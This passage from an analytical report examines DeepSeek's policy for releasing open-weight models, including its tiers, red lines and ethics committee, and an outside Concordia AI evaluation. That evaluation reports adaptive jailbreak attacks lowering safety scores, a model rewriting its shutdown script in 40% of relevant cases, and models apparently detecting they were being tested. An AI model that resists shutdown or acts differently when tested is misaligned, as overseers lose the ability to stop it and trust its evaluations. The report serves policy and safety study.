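| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the frontier models | Analyse the red lines, apply safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get committee approval |
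| L3 | At least as strong as the frontier models | Analyse the red lines, show a documented safety margin and get committee approval |

Each area has its own tier, so a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking still gets a high tier for cyberattacks.

According to Guancha, when DeepSeek analyzes red lines, it refers to the Shanghai lab's Framework 2.0 for five red lines across the four areas and judges them by the three dimensions of E-T-C analysis. DeepSeek also records each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the model adds to what already exists, and how much it contributes to the cumulative total.

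If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not release the model. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek discloses AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open-sourcing models").

#### Who decides, and what outsiders learn

An AI ethics committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two deputies, oversees all this. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts as needed. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) gives the details in English. DeepSeek also keeps the people who test a model separate from those who manage its release.

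That separation is useful because the testers don't have to explain to their own manager why a launch is late. But everyone on the committee works for the company, and most of them probably want the launch to happen.

DeepSeek promises that every general-purpose model will come with a model card, a short document describing the model and its performance. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the areas it covered, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and give reasons for releasing the model. A journalist can check that a card contains these things but would find it much harder to check whether the reasons are good, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out.

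The policy relies partly on licences and terms of use that forbid the harms it describes, but this safeguard looks weak. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use software for nearly any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. Unless DeepSeek changes the licence or attaches separate terms, users have few restrictions to violate. Even if it did, a group planning to attack a waterworks would ignore them.

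#### Where the tiers depart from the framework

The tiers resemble the framework's three zones, which depend on how dangerous a model is, but a model's tier depends on how it compares with what other companies have released.

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. After two months of analysing the red lines, the committee is still undecided. Then Moonshot publishes the weights of a stronger model. DeepSeek's model immediately drops to L1, even though its capabilities haven't changed, and DeepSeek no longer has to analyse the red lines.

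The defence is that DeepSeek's release would now add little marginal risk, and careful analysis is expensive. This holds only if Moonshot's release was acceptable. If Moonshot's stronger model had crossed a red line, that mistake would make every weaker model easier to release. The companion guards against this with red lines that stay fixed whatever rivals release. DeepSeek has a general rule against releases with unacceptable risk, which might catch such a case, but an ordinary assessment is less likely than a careful analysis to find the problem.

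DeepSeek's tests without guardrails are also easier to pass than the companion's. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek removes the filters that run on its servers and tests the model again. In the companion's tests, testers also retrain a copy of the model, which moved the imaginary Heron from the yellow zone to the red.

### Where DeepSeek's policy came from

Framework 2.0 is the only outside framework that the press reports name as a reference for DeepSeek's red lines. They don't mention DeepSeek citing the EU's code of practice, the TC260 framework or China's rules on ethics review. But companies often borrow without citing, and the policy has traces of all four.

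| Feature of DeepSeek's policy | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Red lines judged by environment, threat source and capability | Framework 2.0 |
| List of the benefits of open weights | The open-weight companion |
| "Systemic risk" as the name for all four areas | The EU code |
| Committee of at least seven people with a chair | Chinese rules on ethics review |
| Disclosure of risks and prohibited uses | The TC260 framework, among others |

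DeepSeek could have taken its list of four areas from either Framework 2.0 or the EU code. Framework 2.0 has nearly the same four, and the EU code lists loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The passages on the benefits of openness match more closely. Tse and colleagues write in their summary that open weights speed up academic research, drive economic innovation, increase transparency, keep data under local control, and add customisable defences that "reduce dependence on any single point of failure". Cheng reports that DeepSeek's policy lists the same five benefits in the same order, and also mentions a single point of failure. The similar order and wording are unlikely to be a coincidence, so whoever drafted DeepSeek's policy had almost certainly read the companion or worked with someone who had.

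Concordia AI may be the link between the Shanghai documents and the policy. It co-wrote both documents, offers AI safety consulting, and was testing a DeepSeek model for the company that autumn, though none of this proves that it helped with the policy.

The vocabulary of DeepSeek's policy suggests that it drew on European rules more than on the Shanghai framework. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI systemic risk management policy") quotes the policy's opening, which uses "systemic risk" for all the dangers that frontier models might cause. EU law uses the term in the same way, whereas in the Shanghai framework systemic risk is only one of four categories. The EU code also has developers consider a model's capabilities, its propensities and the resources it can draw on, and DeepSeek's policy covers much the same list. DeepSeek has a legal reason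 to use terms that EU regulators recognise, because Europeans use its models.

DeepSeek's committee seems to be based on Chinese rules. Under trial rules in force since December 2023, organisations doing sensitive research, including in AI, need an ethics review committee of at least seven people with a chair. DeepSeek's committee has exactly that minimum. But the rules also require members from outside the organisation, and DeepSeek invites outsiders only when necessary. If DeepSeek set up the committee to satisfy these rules, it may need to change the membership.

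The TC260 framework's influence is the hardest to assess because the framework covers so much. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that open-source developers and communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and preventing misuse. DeepSeek's model cards, licence terms and public contact channel all fit that advice, and a Chinese company has more reason to please a state standards committee than to please a research institute. But these practices are common, and DeepSeek could have taken them from almost any other source. The TC260 framework does not explain the more unusual parts of the policy, such as the use of E-T-C analysis.

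Announcements by Western companies may have influenced the policy's timing. Liu Xiaojie places it alongside several from the preceding weeks. OpenAI had described pausing internal training to meet its safety standards, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. A company that publishes weights was bound to be asked what it would do.

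DeepSeek therefore adopted the framework's red lines and the method for judging them, added a tier system that often makes them unnecessary, and left out the zones. This is a stronger case of adoption than Z.AI's, because DeepSeek wrote the rules for its own models.

### An outside test of a DeepSeek model

DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI, an outside organization, to test one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November 2026, a week before the policy. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

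The evaluators compared the model with its predecessor from April, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas they tested, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

Those results would probably place the model at L1 throughout, and DeepSeek could publish its weights after an ordinary assessment. But Concordia AI also found that the model beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help users with troubleshooting in the laboratory. Troubleshooting is a bottleneck skill of the kind the framework's yellow lines should detect, but it gets no special attention under DeepSeek's tiers because other companies' models are better at it.

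The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when attackers adapted their methods to its answers. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, but the downloaded model doesn't include them.

The most interesting result for the framework is that the model rewrote the script meant to switch it off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. The condition without guardrails resembles a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues had left loss of control out of the companion for lack of evidence that openness makes it worse, but their own organisation found this result in the same month.

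This evidence is suggestive at best. Concordia AI observed that models often seemed to detect that they were being tested on shutdown benchmarks, which makes the rates hard to interpret. A company that downloads the model could also add guardrails. Still, under its policy, DeepSeek tests for loss of control before any open release, which makes the policy more cautious than the companion on this point.

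The terms of the test were good by industry standards, but the evaluators worked only through DeepSeek's interface, as a customer would. The companion calls for auditors of the strongest open models to have full access, including to the weights. Concordia AI also co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek uses, was paid by DeepSeek for the test, and presumably wants to be hired again. A second evaluator with no part in the framework would make the findings more convincing.

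If "0813" stands for 13 August, as the naming suggests, the assessment came out more than three months after the model, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to decide whether to release that model. It may influence the company's next release.

### A claim of adoption abroad

Zhou's Tsinghua page describes the July 2025 assessment as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name the institutions or specify what they adopted. Adoption would be a notable success, because bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have larger testing programmes of their own.

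The claim is about the test report, not the framework, so "adopted" might mean that someone reused the report's tests, or only that other researchers cited it, which the page mentions in the same sentence. In one documented case, the laboratory adopted someone else's tool. It ran its evaluations with Inspect, software from the British institute, according to AI Frontiers. That is a sensible choice and makes the results easier for foreigners to check.

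Until Zhou or the laboratory names an institution and a test that it uses, the claim is best left out of the count.

### What silence can show

It is less clear whether Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax adopted the framework. Alibaba and Tencent signed the domestic pledge of 2024, and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, which shows an interest in safety policies in general. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first in China written specifically for open-weight release. If that is right, none of the five had published such a policy before December 2026, though any of them could have had a broader or internal policy.

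DeepSeek's case shows that a company's silence can be misleading. DeepSeek reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks but kept the results to itself, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. In the autumn of 2025 it had seemed to have lost interest, because it stayed out of the second round of the domestic pledge. Their report, which relies on unnamed sources in the *South China Morning Post*, suggests that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential.

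The more often companies publish the risk tests they run, the safer it is to assume that a company that has published none has run none. If five of ten developers test for these risks and only one of the five publishes anything, nine developers are silent, and four of those nine run tests. An outsider who assumes that a silent company does no testing would be wrong 44% of the time. In a country where nearly every company that ran such tests published them, the same assumption would almost always be right. China in 2026 is probably closer to the first case.

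The public record described here contains no evidence that any of these five companies rejected the framework. Such evidence might include a company saying that it follows CAICT's or TC260's guidance instead, releasing a model whose own test results put it over one of the framework's red lines, or publishing a full account of how it approved a model without using the framework.

DeepSeek's policy could provide better evidence of adoption if the company restores it. The policy calls for a red-line analysis, an ethics committee vote and a model card with reasons when DeepSeek builds a model that beats every open-weight rival in one of the four areas. Liu Xiaojie notes that the difficulty will come when safety requirements conflict with commercial interests. If DeepSeek then delayed releasing the weights and cited a red line, it would be the first developer to base a release decision on the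 framework.
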